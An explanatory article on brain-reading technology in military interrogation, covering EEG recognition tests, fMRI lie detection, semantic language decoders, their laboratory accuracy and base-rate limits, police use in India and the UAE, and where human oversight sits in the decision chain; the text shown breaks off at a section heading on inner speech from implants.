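# Brain-reading AI in military interrogation and the question of human oversight

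## Basic terms and what militaries are known to do

Brain reading means using a recording of brain activity to infer what a person perceives, knows, intends or imagines. Most of the methods come from medicine and experimental psychology. Armed forces are interested in them mainly to help their own troops, but a recurring idea is that a brain recording might show whether a prisoner is hiding something. Defence establishments are also reconsidering how much a person must decide, supervise or check when AI does part of the work. As of October 2026, no reliable public source documents a military interrogation by brain reading, so the subject consists largely of laboratory results, related practices and arguments about what might follow.

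### From recording to decision

In a hypothetical interrogation, a detainee denies knowing a certain safe house. An examiner fits him with a cap of electrodes and shows him pictures of houses on a screen. Most are unrelated to the investigation, but the safe house appears occasionally. The cap records the electrical activity of his brain, and software scores his responses to the pictures and returns the result "recognised". An officer then decides whether to press him harder, hold him longer, or pass his name to another unit.

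Although the detainee is invented, the test design is real. *Investigative Techniques* (2001), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes it in a review of a commercial version called Brain Fingerprinting. The session involves a recording, an inference and a decision, and oversight can fail at each.

A recording can be bad because an electrode has slipped, the subject keeps moving, or he has taken drugs or alcohol. FBI reviewers complained in 1999 that the developer of Brain Fingerprinting, Lawrence Farwell, had done no research on how drugs and alcohol affect the brain activity he measured. An officer who sees only the word "recognised" cannot detect any of these problems.

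The inference can be wrong even when the recording is clean. Emanuel Donchin, a psychologist who had published the method with Farwell in 1991, told the GAO that a suspect might respond to a photograph of someone from a crime scene because that person looked like a close relative. Outsiders may also be unable to check the inference. In 1993 the CIA, which had paid for Farwell's research, assembled a panel of independent researchers to assess his analytic methods. The panel could not judge their validity because Farwell considered the algorithm proprietary and would not share the details.

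Someone must then decide what the result means. Our detainee may know the safe house because he delivered bread there. An undated *Essay on “brainwave fingerprinting”* on a University of California San Diego website compares the EEG result to an ordinary fingerprint in a bank, which is relevant if the accused swears he never went in but does not prove that he robbed it. The essay favours leaving the judgement of guilt to people and strongly opposes giving it to a computer. Human judgement protects the detainee only if the officer understands how little a "recognised" result proves.

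Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must start or approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves individual actions or can stop them. The phrases are most familiar from debates about weapons, but they also apply to interrogation. The officer above is in the loop for the decision about the detainee. If the software chose each new question while he watched and could stop it, he would be on the loop for the questioning. If a high score automatically extended the man's detention, the officer would be out of the loop for that decision. One session can mix these arrangements, and usually nobody approves the scoring of each brain response, so the claim that "a human is in the loop" is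 vague unless it specifies which step the human controls.

### How the recordings work

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The equipment, which consists of sensors, an amplifier and a computer, is fairly cheap and portable. EEG can time a signal to within a few thousandths of a second but gives only a rough idea of where in the brain it arose. The response to a single picture is small and gets lost in the brain's other activity, so the examiner shows each kind of item many times and averages the responses. If the background activity is random with respect to the pictures, averaging $n$ responses reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred presentations leave a tenth of the noise. In recognition tests, the examiner checks the averaged wave for the P300, a positive voltage that peaks roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after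 a rare or meaningful item appears.

All this assumes a subject who sits fairly still and looks at the screen. Blinking and jaw clenching produce electrical signals that are often larger than the brain signals being measured. Laboratory EEG also generally uses conductive gel under each sensor. Neurable, a Boston company that sells EEG headphones, uses dry fabric sensors instead and says that the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared its headphones with traditional research equipment. Better dry sensors would make EEG easier to wear for a long time, but they would not prevent a wearer from deliberately spoiling the recording.

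Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the increased flow of oxygenated blood to active brain tissue. It locates brain activity much more precisely than EEG but tracks it much more slowly, since blood flow lags behind the nerve cells by several seconds. The subject has to lie inside a large magnet and keep his head still to within a few millimetres. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observe that neuroimaging methods remain expensive and hard to transport, which limits their operational use. An army could scan a prisoner in a hospital but could not move the scanner to a checkpoint.

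Implanted electrodes give the most detailed recordings. Surgeons can lay them on the surface of the brain, a method called electrocorticography, or insert them into the tissue for still greater precision. Both methods require opening the skull, and people generally get these implants for a medical reason or as volunteers in a trial. Results from implants are therefore weak evidence of what an interrogator could learn from a prisoner wearing a sensor cap.

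Inferring thoughts from these instruments' recordings requires a decoder, a machine-learning model that turns recorded brain activity into a label, an image or words. A decoder learns from examples for which somebody already knows the right answer. Neurable's consumer headphones, which Military Times described in January 2026, are a simple example. The company's algorithm links brainwaves to how fast and accurately users finish tasks, with and without distraction. When a wearer's brainwaves later resemble those linked to flagging attention, an app suggests a break.

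The headphones can be trained on speed and accuracy because both are easy to measure. To train a decoder for lies or hidden knowledge, an interrogator would need many recordings from people whose lies or knowledge were already established. Volunteers can provide these because the experimenter tells them what to conceal, but prisoners mostly can't, since what they are hiding, if anything, is what the interrogator is trying to find out. A decoder trained on cooperative volunteers may also perform differently on a frightened prisoner who has not slept.

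### Interrogation, vetting and analysis

Interrogation here means questioning a captured or detained person to obtain information. The US Department of Defense's directive on the subject, *DoDD 3115.09* (2008), treats intelligence interrogations, detainee debriefings and tactical questioning as separate activities. In all three, the person being questioned is in custody.

A vetting interview is the questioning of an employee or applicant who seeks access to secrets. Under the Department of Defense's polygraph instruction, *DoDI 5210.91* (2010), the Pentagon may deny staff access to certain information if they refuse the test. The pressure on them is real, since they could lose a clearance and perhaps a career, but they don't risk their liberty. Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) covers the Pentagon's current polygraph project, which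 counts as vetting because the agency behind it vets clearance holders and applicants.

Intelligence analysis is the study of material already collected. Brain technology might be used here too, but on the analyst rather than the source. Mantellassi and Madziwa mention interfaces that could let operators go through surveillance data faster. A headline about "brain technology for intelligence" can thus refer to a willing analyst, a job applicant or a prisoner, and we can infer rather little about one of these cases from evidence about another.

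### The public record

According to the GAO, the CIA gave Farwell about $1 million between 1991 and 1993 to study how to detect concealed information from brain waves, after helping to fund related work in the 1980s. By 2001, officials of the CIA, the Defense Department, the FBI and the Secret Service all said they did not foresee using his technique. Their main reason was that the examiner must already have details that only the guilty person and the investigators know. The CIA and the Defense Department mainly wanted a tool for screening staff, where nobody yet knows whether there is anything to find. CIA officials gave the example of spying, where an investigator would struggle to choose telling details of an act that may never have happened. They also disliked needing a trained scientist to run each test.

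The technique would have the same problem in much military interrogation, where the goal is often to learn something the interrogator does not know. A recognition test can confirm the address of a safe house only if someone has already guessed it.

The Pentagon's Polygraph Institute told the GAO that it was funding other brain-wave research on deception, out of a research budget of $400,000 a year. Neurotech Reports' *Brain Fingerprinting* (2001) recorded that in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Farwell would not say whether the US government planned to use his system on people detained on suspicion of terrorism. A vendor's silence is weak evidence either way. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later filed a freedom-of-information request asking the Pentagon, the CIA and three other agencies for all records on the use of fMRI, EEG and similar methods to detect deception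 or support interrogation. The request shows that the ACLU suspected such use, but it does not establish that a programme existed.

The nearest thing to a field precedent is a pocket-sized lie detector called the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System, or PCASS, which the US Army prepared to send to soldiers in Afghanistan in 2008. *GIs in Afghanistan to get hand-held lie detectors*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox News, explained that sensors on the interviewee's hand measured stress and heart rate, and the device showed green for truthful, red for untruthful and yellow for inconclusive. *Counterintelligence in Afghanistan* (Reis, 2020) confirms that it was used for the initial screening of suspects there. The Pentagon's instruction forbids its use on "U.S. persons" except in training. A military has therefore already given soldiers a machine's result to use when judging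 foreigners. This makes the detainee in the cap less far-fetched, but it is not evidence that a brain-based version exists.

Pentagon rules might allow brain-reading in interrogations. A 2007 directive introduced the term "credibility assessment". According to FAS's *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007), the term covers "existing as well as potential techniques" for assessing truthfulness from physiological reactions and behaviour. A 2008 interrogation directive allows credibility assessments in support of interrogations, under the polygraph programme's rules. Neither provision mentions the brain, so their application to brain-reading is an inference.

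Writers on military neuroscience have for years raised the possibility of using it in interrogation. In *Neurotechnologies and Future Warfare*, Rickli divides military neurotechnology into three classes: deception detection and interrogation, the enhancement of soldiers, and brain–computer interfaces, which link brain signals to a computer. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a US naval commander who had asked in print whether one could interrogate somebody simply by connecting them to such an interface. He agreed to an interview but then canceled it, citing orders from Defense Department officials.

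UNIDIR's primer, published in November 2025, is more cautious. Mantellassi and Madziwa list interrogation among the potential military uses of neurotechnology because fMRI "may hold potential for lie detection", but they give no example of an armed force that has tried it. They cite the "recent studies" behind this claim through a 2017 review. They judge that military neurotechnology is still in its very early stages and less developed than the civilian kind, with much of the research confined to laboratories in a limited number of countries. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes that the United States and China are already field-testing brain–computer interfaces. Both accounts can be right, because these interfaces are a broad class and even trying a headset on a volunteer airman is a field test of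 one.

Much of the traceable money goes to research on airmen. The Air Force's project with Neurable is the best documented. The award record, SBIR's *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), lists $1,200,553 for work from June 2025 to February 2027. Neurable is to adapt its EEG headphones for off-duty wear and an EEG-equipped hearing protector for duty, and to write algorithms that track attention, stress, mental fatigue, reaction time and signs of mild brain injury. The study will compare brainwaves with measured performance under different conditions, such as memory with and without sleep deprivation. None of this work is meant to detect lies or concealed knowledge.

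But the feedback is meant to go to the commander as well as the wearer, which worries some observers. James Giordano of the National Defense University, speaking for himself, told Military Times that any use of neural data requires continuing informed consent, with freedom to opt out without penalty. William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory replied that participants in its research are fully informed beforehand. Detainees have no comparable freedom to decline, which is one reason success with airmen would not carry over to them.

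Other American projects also serve the military. Arctop, a brain-interface company, announced a $1.25 million Air Force contract to decode cadets' brain activity during simulated training and adjust the exercises in response. The Air Force Research Laboratory is working on a system to help airmen learn faster, according to Jordan's *AFRL neurotechnology partnership aims to accelerate learning*.

Outside the United States, China has the most visible activity. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* describes a Beijing AI laboratory, led by a major general of the People's Liberation Army, that has stepped up hiring for brain–computer interface research since 2023. Few of its staff seem to disclose their employer on recruitment sites, which the foundation takes as a hint that some of the work is sensitive. That may be right, but hiring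 patterns do not show what the work is for. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, is alarmed about Chinese progress, but its *Cognitive Warfare* found no public information that China currently fields working military brain–computer interfaces. Police forces in India and the United Arab Emirates have used EEG tests in criminal investigations, but no reliable public source shows any military using them on a detainee. Secret programmes would not appear in such sources, so undocumented cases could exist.

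## Testing for recognition and for lies

Recognition and lying are different things, and researchers test for them in different ways. The software in the safe-house example returned only the word "recognised", but an officer might take this to mean that the detainee was lying, because he had denied knowing the house.

The World Economic Forum's *If a brain can be caught lying, should we admit that evidence* (2017) describes the main methods. A polygraph examiner asks direct questions, such as "did you kill your wife?", and measures heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. Researchers who use fMRI for lie detection look for a pattern of brain activity that accompanies lying. In a concealed information test, the examiner presents details that only someone involved would know and checks whether the person recognises them, so the person need not make any statement.

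A test for recognition does not show whether someone is lying, or the reverse. An innocent witness to a bombing recognises the street where it happened, and so does the man who planted the bomb. A detainee who has never seen the safe house can still lie about his name. Kevin Strickland, whose case Policing Insight recounts, spent 42 years in an American prison for a triple murder because an eyewitness wrongly identified him. A witness who believes her own mistaken identification is not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag her statement.

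Descriptions of the technology often blur the distinction between testing for recognition and testing for lies. Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System* (2026) lists EEG methods as candidates for both "memory detection and truthfulness assessment". Most of the peer-reviewed EEG work came from the laboratory of Peter Rosenfeld, a psychologist at Northwestern University. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020), a review of the research for lawyers, quotes him and his colleagues as denying that the usual test detects lies. The test aims only to find out whether a suspect recognises certain information.

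### The P300 test, step by step

For a concealed information test based on the P300, the examiner first chooses three kinds of item. The probe is the detail of interest, here a picture of the safe house. The irrelevant items are pictures of similar houses unrelated to the investigation. The target is a picture of another unrelated house, which the examiner points out beforehand and asks the detainee to acknowledge by pressing a special button. Anyone who follows the instructions should produce a P300 to the target. If the detainee doesn't, the recording is bad or he isn't paying attention.

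Murphy and Rissman consider the choice of items the most important part of the method. If the safe house is the only house with a guard at the door, it will stand out to everybody.

The pictures then appear one at a time in a mixed order. A reliable P300 typically requires several hundred presentations in total. Suppose the examiner shows the safe house (the probe) 60 times, the target 60 times and four irrelevant houses 60 times each. For each type of picture, the software averages the EEG that follows each presentation. The average for the probe should resemble the average for the target if the detainee knows the safe house, and the average for the irrelevant houses if he doesn't.

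Two averages never match exactly, so the examiner needs a way to tell a real difference from noise. Let $D$ be the average P300 to the probe minus the average P300 to the irrelevant items. If the response to a single picture varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error in $D$ is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_P}+\frac{1}{n_I}}$$

where $n_P$ and $n_I$ are the numbers of probe and irrelevant presentations. With an invented but plausible $\sigma$ of 15 microvolts, 60 probes and 240 irrelevant pictures give an error of about 2.2 microvolts. A measured difference of 4 microvolts would then be nearly twice the error. With a quarter as many pictures the error doubles, and the same 4 microvolts could easily be noise.

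Many laboratories make the comparison with a method called the bootstrap. The software draws 60 responses at random from the 60 recorded probe responses, allowing duplicates, and does the same with the 240 irrelevant ones. It averages each set, notes which average is larger, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the probe average is larger in at least 90% of the repetitions, the verdict is "recognised". In the example above, it would be larger in about 97% of them, but with a quarter as many pictures the figure would fall to about 82%, and the test would wrongly classify the same man as ignorant.

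The 90% line is a convention. For someone who has never seen the house, the two averages don't truly differ, but noise alone will put him over the line about one time in ten. A stricter line would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people who do know the house. Some examiners also allow an "indeterminate" verdict for results in between. In their 1991 study, Farwell and Donchin tested 20 volunteers on mock espionage scenarios. They classified 87.5% of the cases correctly, made no errors, and left the rest indeterminate.

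Testing several secret details reduces the risk from noise. If each of three independent tests has a 10% false-alarm rate, an uninvolved person will fail all three only once in a thousand times. However, the interrogator then needs three details that have stayed secret, and the CIA had already found it hard to come up with one. The calculation also covers only errors caused by noise. An innocent man who knows the safe house for some other reason may well know the street and the owner too, and so fail all three tests.

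### Accuracy in the laboratory and its limits

EEG studies of recognition often report accuracy above 90%, according to Murphy and Rissman. In one of the more realistic experiments they describe, John Meixner and Rosenfeld had volunteers wear a small camera for four hours of an ordinary day. The next day, they watched words on a screen while an EEG recorded their responses. For 12 of the volunteers, some words referred to things they had done, such as visiting a grocery store. Another 12 saw only words unrelated to their day. The EEG separated the two groups perfectly.

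This is impressive, because nobody had told the volunteers to memorise anything. But 12 people are too few to establish a low error rate. Even with no false positives among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. The experimenters also had video of each volunteer's day and could choose words they knew to be relevant, whereas an interrogator often has to guess. Murphy and Rissman ask whether a photograph of a terrorist training camp would trigger recognition in someone who had never seen the camp from that angle.

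Leaked details cause a more basic problem. In another P300 experiment, some participants received instructions to steal a ring but did not go through with it. Their results were "essentially indistinguishable" from those of participants who had committed the mock theft. Rosenfeld's group therefore advises that only the police, perpetrators, eyewitnesses and victims should know the details used in a test. That rule would be hard to follow in a detention camp, where prisoners talk to one another and interrogators may have mentioned the safe house in earlier questioning.

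Guilty people can also fail to respond. Memory for incidental details is often poor, and Rosenfeld's group acknowledges that its tests are less sensitive to such details than to well-rehearsed information. A fighter who entered the safe house once, at night, may not remember what the front looks like. Memories of striking events can remain detectable for weeks. Students whom researchers had told to steal an exam paper were as easy to detect a month later as on the day of the theft. But that test used only the stolen exam itself, which a thief is unlikely to forget. It is less clear how long people remember minor details, and nobody has adequately studied how the stress of a real interrogation affects the test.

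Topildiev (2026) writes, in a law journal article favourable to brain fingerprinting, that the technique can establish the presence or absence of specific information in memory. The claim about absence is weaker, because a missing P300 (the brain response taken as a sign of recognition) may mean that the person tested was never at the scene, was there but noticed nothing, has forgotten, or spoiled the test.

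Subjects can spoil the test because its verdict depends on comparing their responses to the probe with their responses to irrelevant items. Someone who deliberately strengthens his responses to the irrelevant items shrinks the difference. This problem is older than brain recording. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, an overview from 2012, describes mental countermeasures as perhaps the most harmful, since the examiner cannot see them. In two studies they reduced the accuracy of tests based on sweating, but not of tests based on breathing.

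Rosenfeld's laboratory responded with a new design, the Complex Trial Protocol. In the older three-item test, recognising the probe and watching for the target compete for the subject's attention. According to *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain‐based feedback concealed information*, the new protocol separates the two tasks, which makes the response to the probe larger and harder to mask. It still detected more than 80% of volunteers with guilty knowledge who had been trained in one of the more effective countermeasures, compared with over 90% normally. Murphy and Rissman judge that countermeasures have a modest effect on a well-built version of this test and may work only for highly trained people. That is some reassurance for police, who mostly deal with untrained suspects, but a military interrogator might face an intelligence officer who has prepared for capture.

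### Recognition in the scanner

Researchers have also tested recognition with fMRI, which covers the whole brain, including structures involved in memory that are too deep for scalp sensors to reach. They train a decoder on patterns of activity across many regions instead of looking for one characteristic wave. The trained decoder can judge a person's response to a picture shown only once. Rissman, who helped develop this work, openly acknowledges its limits.

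In a 2010 experiment, participants studied 200 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, in a scanner, they saw those faces mixed with 200 new ones and pressed a button to indicate whether they recognised each. A decoder trained on scans from the faces they had judged correctly could tell old faces from new with 83% accuracy, rising to 95% for its most confident judgements. It also worked on people whose data it had not been trained on, as a decoder for interrogation would have to.

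The participants judged only about 70% of the faces correctly. When they thought they recognised a new face or failed to recognise an old one, the decoder did little better than chance at identifying which faces they had seen. It was detecting the experience of recognition, whether or not the recognition was correct. A scan would therefore not have exposed the kind of sincere mistake that can send an innocent man to prison, and it might even have made the witness look more reliable.

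Real-life memories gave better results. Rissman and colleagues had participants wear a camera on a necklace for three weeks, then scanned their brains while they looked at photographs from their own lives and from other people's. The decoder distinguished the two with 91% accuracy on average and at least 80% for every participant. Memories three to four weeks old were as easy to detect as those one to two weeks old. However, the participants made so few mistakes that the experimenters could not check whether the decoder could separate true memories from false ones.

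A 2015 mock-crime experiment by another group comes closer to what an interrogator would want to know. Some participants planned and carried out a theft, others only planned it, and a third group read some of the details in a neutral setting. The decoder could detect whether a person knew the details, but it did no better than chance at identifying whether the person had learned them by committing the crime, planning it or reading about it.

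Some evidence suggests that the brain handles lived and second-hand experience differently. Rissman's group let participants preview some of the photographs the day before the scan. Activity in one network of brain regions better indicated whether a photograph came from the participant's own life, while activity in another better indicated whether the participant had previewed it. A future test might use this difference, but the finding so far covers only cooperative volunteers and their everyday personal memories, and it does not remedy the failure in the mock-crime experiment.

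Accuracy depended heavily on cooperation. When researchers in a follow-up to the face experiment asked participants to disguise what they recognised using a simple mental strategy, accuracy fell to chance. Murphy and Rissman suspect several of these limits are biological. Better scanners and newer machine-learning models can extract more from a recording, but they can't recover a detail the person never stored. They may also be unable to correct a false memory if it leaves the same trace as a true one.

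### Looking for lies with fMRI

In a typical fMRI lie-detection experiment, the experimenter tells volunteers to answer some questions truthfully and lie about others. The researchers then subtract the brain activity during true answers from the activity during lies. They often find more activity during lies in parts of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control. This makes sense, since a liar has to hold back the truth and produce something else.

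But the same regions also become active when people concentrate, resist a habitual answer or deal with conflicting information. A frightened prisoner who is choosing truthful words carefully may be doing all of these things, so extra activity could occur whether the prisoner is lying or telling the truth.

The usual finding is also about averages, and an average difference between groups can be real while saying little about any one person. Psychologists measure such differences with $d$, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within each group. Suppose the scores of liars and truth-tellers follow bell curves of equal width and the examiner draws the line halfway between the averages. The share of each group on the wrong side of the line is then

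$$\text{error rate} = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Concealed information tests that measure the body instead of the brain provide some real values of $d$. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* cites a meta-analysis of laboratory studies that found 1.55 for sweating, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. Psychologists would call all of these large. Yet under the assumptions above, they correspond to error rates of 22%, 29% and 33% in each group. Getting both error rates down to 10% would take a $d$ of about 2.6.

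A statistically significant difference between liars and truth-tellers does not show that a method can judge an individual, because significance depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the difference. With 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers, a difference of half a standard deviation ($d = 0.5$) would be highly significant, but the best dividing line would still misclassify 40% of people. Before using a method to judge a detainee, researchers have to show how often it is right about people whose data were not used to develop it.

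In a 2009 study by Andrew Kozel and colleagues, one group of volunteers destroyed and stole discs containing incriminating video footage, while another group did not. Everyone denied the sabotage in the scanner. The researchers first gave 36 participants an easier test, about whether they had taken a ring or a watch, and kept only the 25 whose lies the scan had correctly identified, a selection that favoured the method. Among those who then received a verdict on the sabotage, the software flagged all nine saboteurs. It also flagged 10 of the 15 innocent people, an error rate that would make it of little use to an interrogator.

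Countermeasures also work against fMRI. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that their fMRI method identified deception in individual participants with 100% accuracy when they cooperated and 33% when they used countermeasures learned beforehand. The participants were concealing information in a recognition-style task, so the result weakens the case for using fMRI to test for either recognition or lies.

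Laboratory lies also differ from real ones because the volunteer is obeying the experimenter when he lies, and nothing bad happens to him if the scan exposes it. A prisoner may be lying to protect his family. It is hard to say whether this would make his lies easier or harder to detect, and ethical experiments can't reproduce his situation. Systems meant to detect lies from voice, face or text have similar difficulties, but they do not read the brain.

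### Police use in India and the United Arab Emirates

*UN warns against technology used to read citizens' minds* (Moens, New York Times, October 2026) reports that Indian police have used the Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature test, or BEOS, for two decades. They have applied it in hundreds of serious cases, including murder, rape and terrorism. An Indian government committee set up to review the test called it "sub-optimal" in 2008, and the international scientific community has not validated it.

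That same year an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, Udit Bharati, relying partly on a BEOS result. The police had turned to the test after ordinary interviews failed to establish whether she was guilty, according to Police Professional. Sharma wore a cap with 32 electrodes and listened in silence to a first-person account of the crime, with lines such as "I got arsenic from the shop". The software classified her as having "experiential knowledge" of planning the murder, buying the arsenic and giving Bharati the poisoned food.

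BEOS is meant to go further than the P300 test by showing that a person lived through an event rather than just knew about it. The decoder in the 2015 mock-crime experiment failed to make this distinction, even though it used an fMRI scanner and the researchers knew what the volunteers had done. The statements that Sharma heard also came from the investigators' theory of the case. If they had told her that theory in the earlier interviews, she would have known the details whether or not she was guilty.

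In the six months after Sharma's test, the same laboratory supplied evidence in two more murder convictions. BEOS results are now inadmissible in Indian courts, and the Supreme Court has ruled against compulsory testing. But police can still use a result to decide whom to pursue. An error at that stage may be harder to discover because no judge or defence expert examines the recording.

Less is known about the use of these tests in the United Arab Emirates. Dubai's police announced in 2021 that they had used a brain-fingerprinting test in a murder investigation. Even if the suspect was guilty, the announcement is weak evidence that the test is accurate, because it came from the force that ran the test. To estimate an error rate, outsiders would need to know how many people the police tested and how many innocent people produced a positive result.

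Supporters argue that police already rely on weak evidence and that a brain test might improve on it. Michel Funicelli, a police-studies lecturer and former Canadian police officer, makes this case in Policing Insight. He cites wrongful convictions based on eyewitness accounts, including Strickland's, and recommends brainwave tests as a cheap, non-invasive way to check whether witnesses and suspects recognise details of a crime. He is right that eyewitnesses are unreliable, but the face experiment suggests that a test would often confirm what a mistaken witness sincerely believes. The proposal is more convincing for suspects, provided the police have kept the details secret.

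In 2025, INTERPOL and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) invited submissions on neurotechnology in criminal justice from police, companies, academics and civil society. Their joint report appeared in November 2026. *Can the police monitor a suspect's brain during interrogation?* (McCay and Hamer, 2026) introduces the report by asking whether police could make a murder suspect wear a brain monitor and then use the recording to try to convict him. A separate report by the UN Secretary-General warns against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness" (quoted in allAfrica's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?*). Both reports concern criminal justice, but this warning applies equally to military prisoners.

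### What a positive result would mean

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags when few of those tested have the knowledge the interrogator is looking for.

Suppose a camp holds 1,000 detainees, of whom 20 know where a weapons cache is. A brain test that catches 90% of those who know and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't will flag 18 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 people flagged, or 15.5%, will know where the cache is. If an officer orders harsher treatment for everyone flagged, more than five out of six of the people he mistreats will not have that information.

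The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let $p$ be the base rate, meaning the share of people tested who have the knowledge. Let $s$ be the share of those people whom the test catches and $f$ the share of the others whom it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged person has the knowledge is

$$P(\text{knows}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

Keeping the same test and changing only the base rate gives very different results:

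| Detainees per 1,000 who know | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who know |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The test is therefore most informative about people the interrogator already has good reason to suspect, and least informative when used to screen everyone in a camp. A vendor's brochure would give the same "90% accurate" figure for every row. An interrogator rarely knows which row applies, because he would need to know before testing how many prisoners have the information.

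A negative result looks better in this example, because only two of the 884 people the test clears know about the cache. But 98% of the detainees knew nothing to begin with, so clearing someone lowers the chance that he knows from 2% to about 0.2%. That might help an officer decide whom to release, as long as the test catches 90% of those who know. It would not catch that many if the two dozen most dangerous prisoners had learned countermeasures.

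Improved accuracy would help less than it seems. In the hypothetical camp, a test that caught 95% of those who know and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would identify 68 people, 19 of them (28%) correctly.

For nine out of ten flagged people to have the knowledge at the original base rate, a test that catches 90% of those who have it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 490. To be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, researchers would have to test nearly 1,500 innocent people, compared with the 12 in Meixner and Rosenfeld's experiment, and wrongly flag none of them.

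An army might try to solve this problem by retesting everyone on the list. If the errors on the two tests were independent, about 16 of the 18 who know and 10 of the 98 who don't would fail again, and the share of correct names would rise to 62%. Retesting removes errors caused by random noise, but it doesn't help a man who passes the cache on his way to work or heard about it from another prisoner, because he will recognise the picture again.

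## Decoding words and images, and whether the subject must cooperate

A recognition test such as the P300 test can only check details that the interrogator already has. A content decoder is supposed to supply the details itself, as a sentence, a description or a picture, without anyone listing possible answers beforehand. In theory, this would solve the problem that put the CIA off brain fingerprinting.

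Researchers decoded images before words. According to *The Autonomous Mind*, an article on the right to freedom of thought, early decoders could tell which of a few kinds of object, such as a face, a house or a cat, a person was looking at. Later ones could predict which new image someone was viewing, reconstruct what they saw, and predict which objects people had dreamt of. Continuous speech is harder to decode with fMRI because a speaker says another dozen words before the blood flow catches up.

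### The semantic decoder of 2023

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) at the University of Texas at Austin found a way around this, described in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. The researchers used a language model to turn the words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context. They then fitted a regression for each small cube of brain tissue to predict its activity from those numbers. The resulting encoding model predicts how one particular brain would respond to any sentence, including ones the volunteer has never heard.

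To decode a new recording, a language model proposes many possible word sequences and the encoding model predicts the brain's response to each. The software keeps the sequences whose predicted responses best match the recording, extends them by a few words, and repeats. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, call this a Bayesian approach. If $w$ is a word sequence and $r$ the recording, then

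$$P(w\mid r)\propto P(r\mid w)\,P(w)$$

where the encoding model supplies $P(r\mid w)$ and the language model supplies $P(w)$, the plausibility of the words as English. If the recording is mostly noise, $P(r\mid w)$ is about the same for every candidate and $P(w)$ settles the matter. The output still reads like ordinary English, so its fluency is no evidence that it reflects what the person was thinking.

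When one volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) gives this example and explains that the decoder more often captured the gist than the exact words. The decoder did less well on other passages. In one from the same story, the narrator describes a woman who washes dogs, keeps horses back home and wants to become a vet. The text decoded from the first volunteer describes a man with a degree in art history and a PhD, the second someone who does electrical work, and the third a teacher at an engineering school. All three texts reflected the passage's general subject of education and work but got the particulars wrong.

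The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Matuschak (2023), in his notes on the study, gives a rate of 92 to 94% and calls it misleading because the decoder is designed to capture the gist. That is fair if the purpose is to help a patient communicate, but the high error rate matters in an interrogation, where the interrogator may need the exact words of a name or a street.

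The decoder also worked, to a limited extent, when volunteers heard no speech. When they imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output. The decoder also produced rough descriptions of events in silent films that the volunteers watched.

### Borrowing a decoder from other people

In 2023, the need to collect training data from each person looked like a strong protection against decoding without consent. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and few people would lie in a scanner for 16 hours against their will. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) thought there was "likely a very long way to go" before anyone needed to worry about scanners detecting thoughts.

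The Texas group soon reduced the requirement. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) treated each of three participants in turn as the newcomer. They trained decoders on the other two participants' brain responses to ten hours of stories each. Then they recorded all three people's brain activity during the same 70 minutes of silent films and fitted a conversion that predicts the other two's activity from the newcomer's. This allowed the existing decoders to process the newcomer's response to a story.

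The borrowed decoders scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance on a new story, or 9.2 when the 70 minutes were stories instead of films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the newcomer's own data scored 15.3. These scores measure similarity of meaning, so the borrowed decoders did not necessarily recover more than half as many words. They beat decoders trained from scratch on the same small amount of the newcomer's data. In the 2025 journal version, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Huth and Tang present the technique as a way to help patients who cannot follow the stories normally needed for training.

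Seventy minutes may not be the minimum. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, transferred maps of what each brain area responds to and found that the maps improved as they added reference participants. However, they had only four participants in all and did not decode text. By contrast, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) concludes that a lot of data from each person helps a decoder more than data from several people, at least with eight participants and 13.5 hours from each.

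### Inner speech from implants

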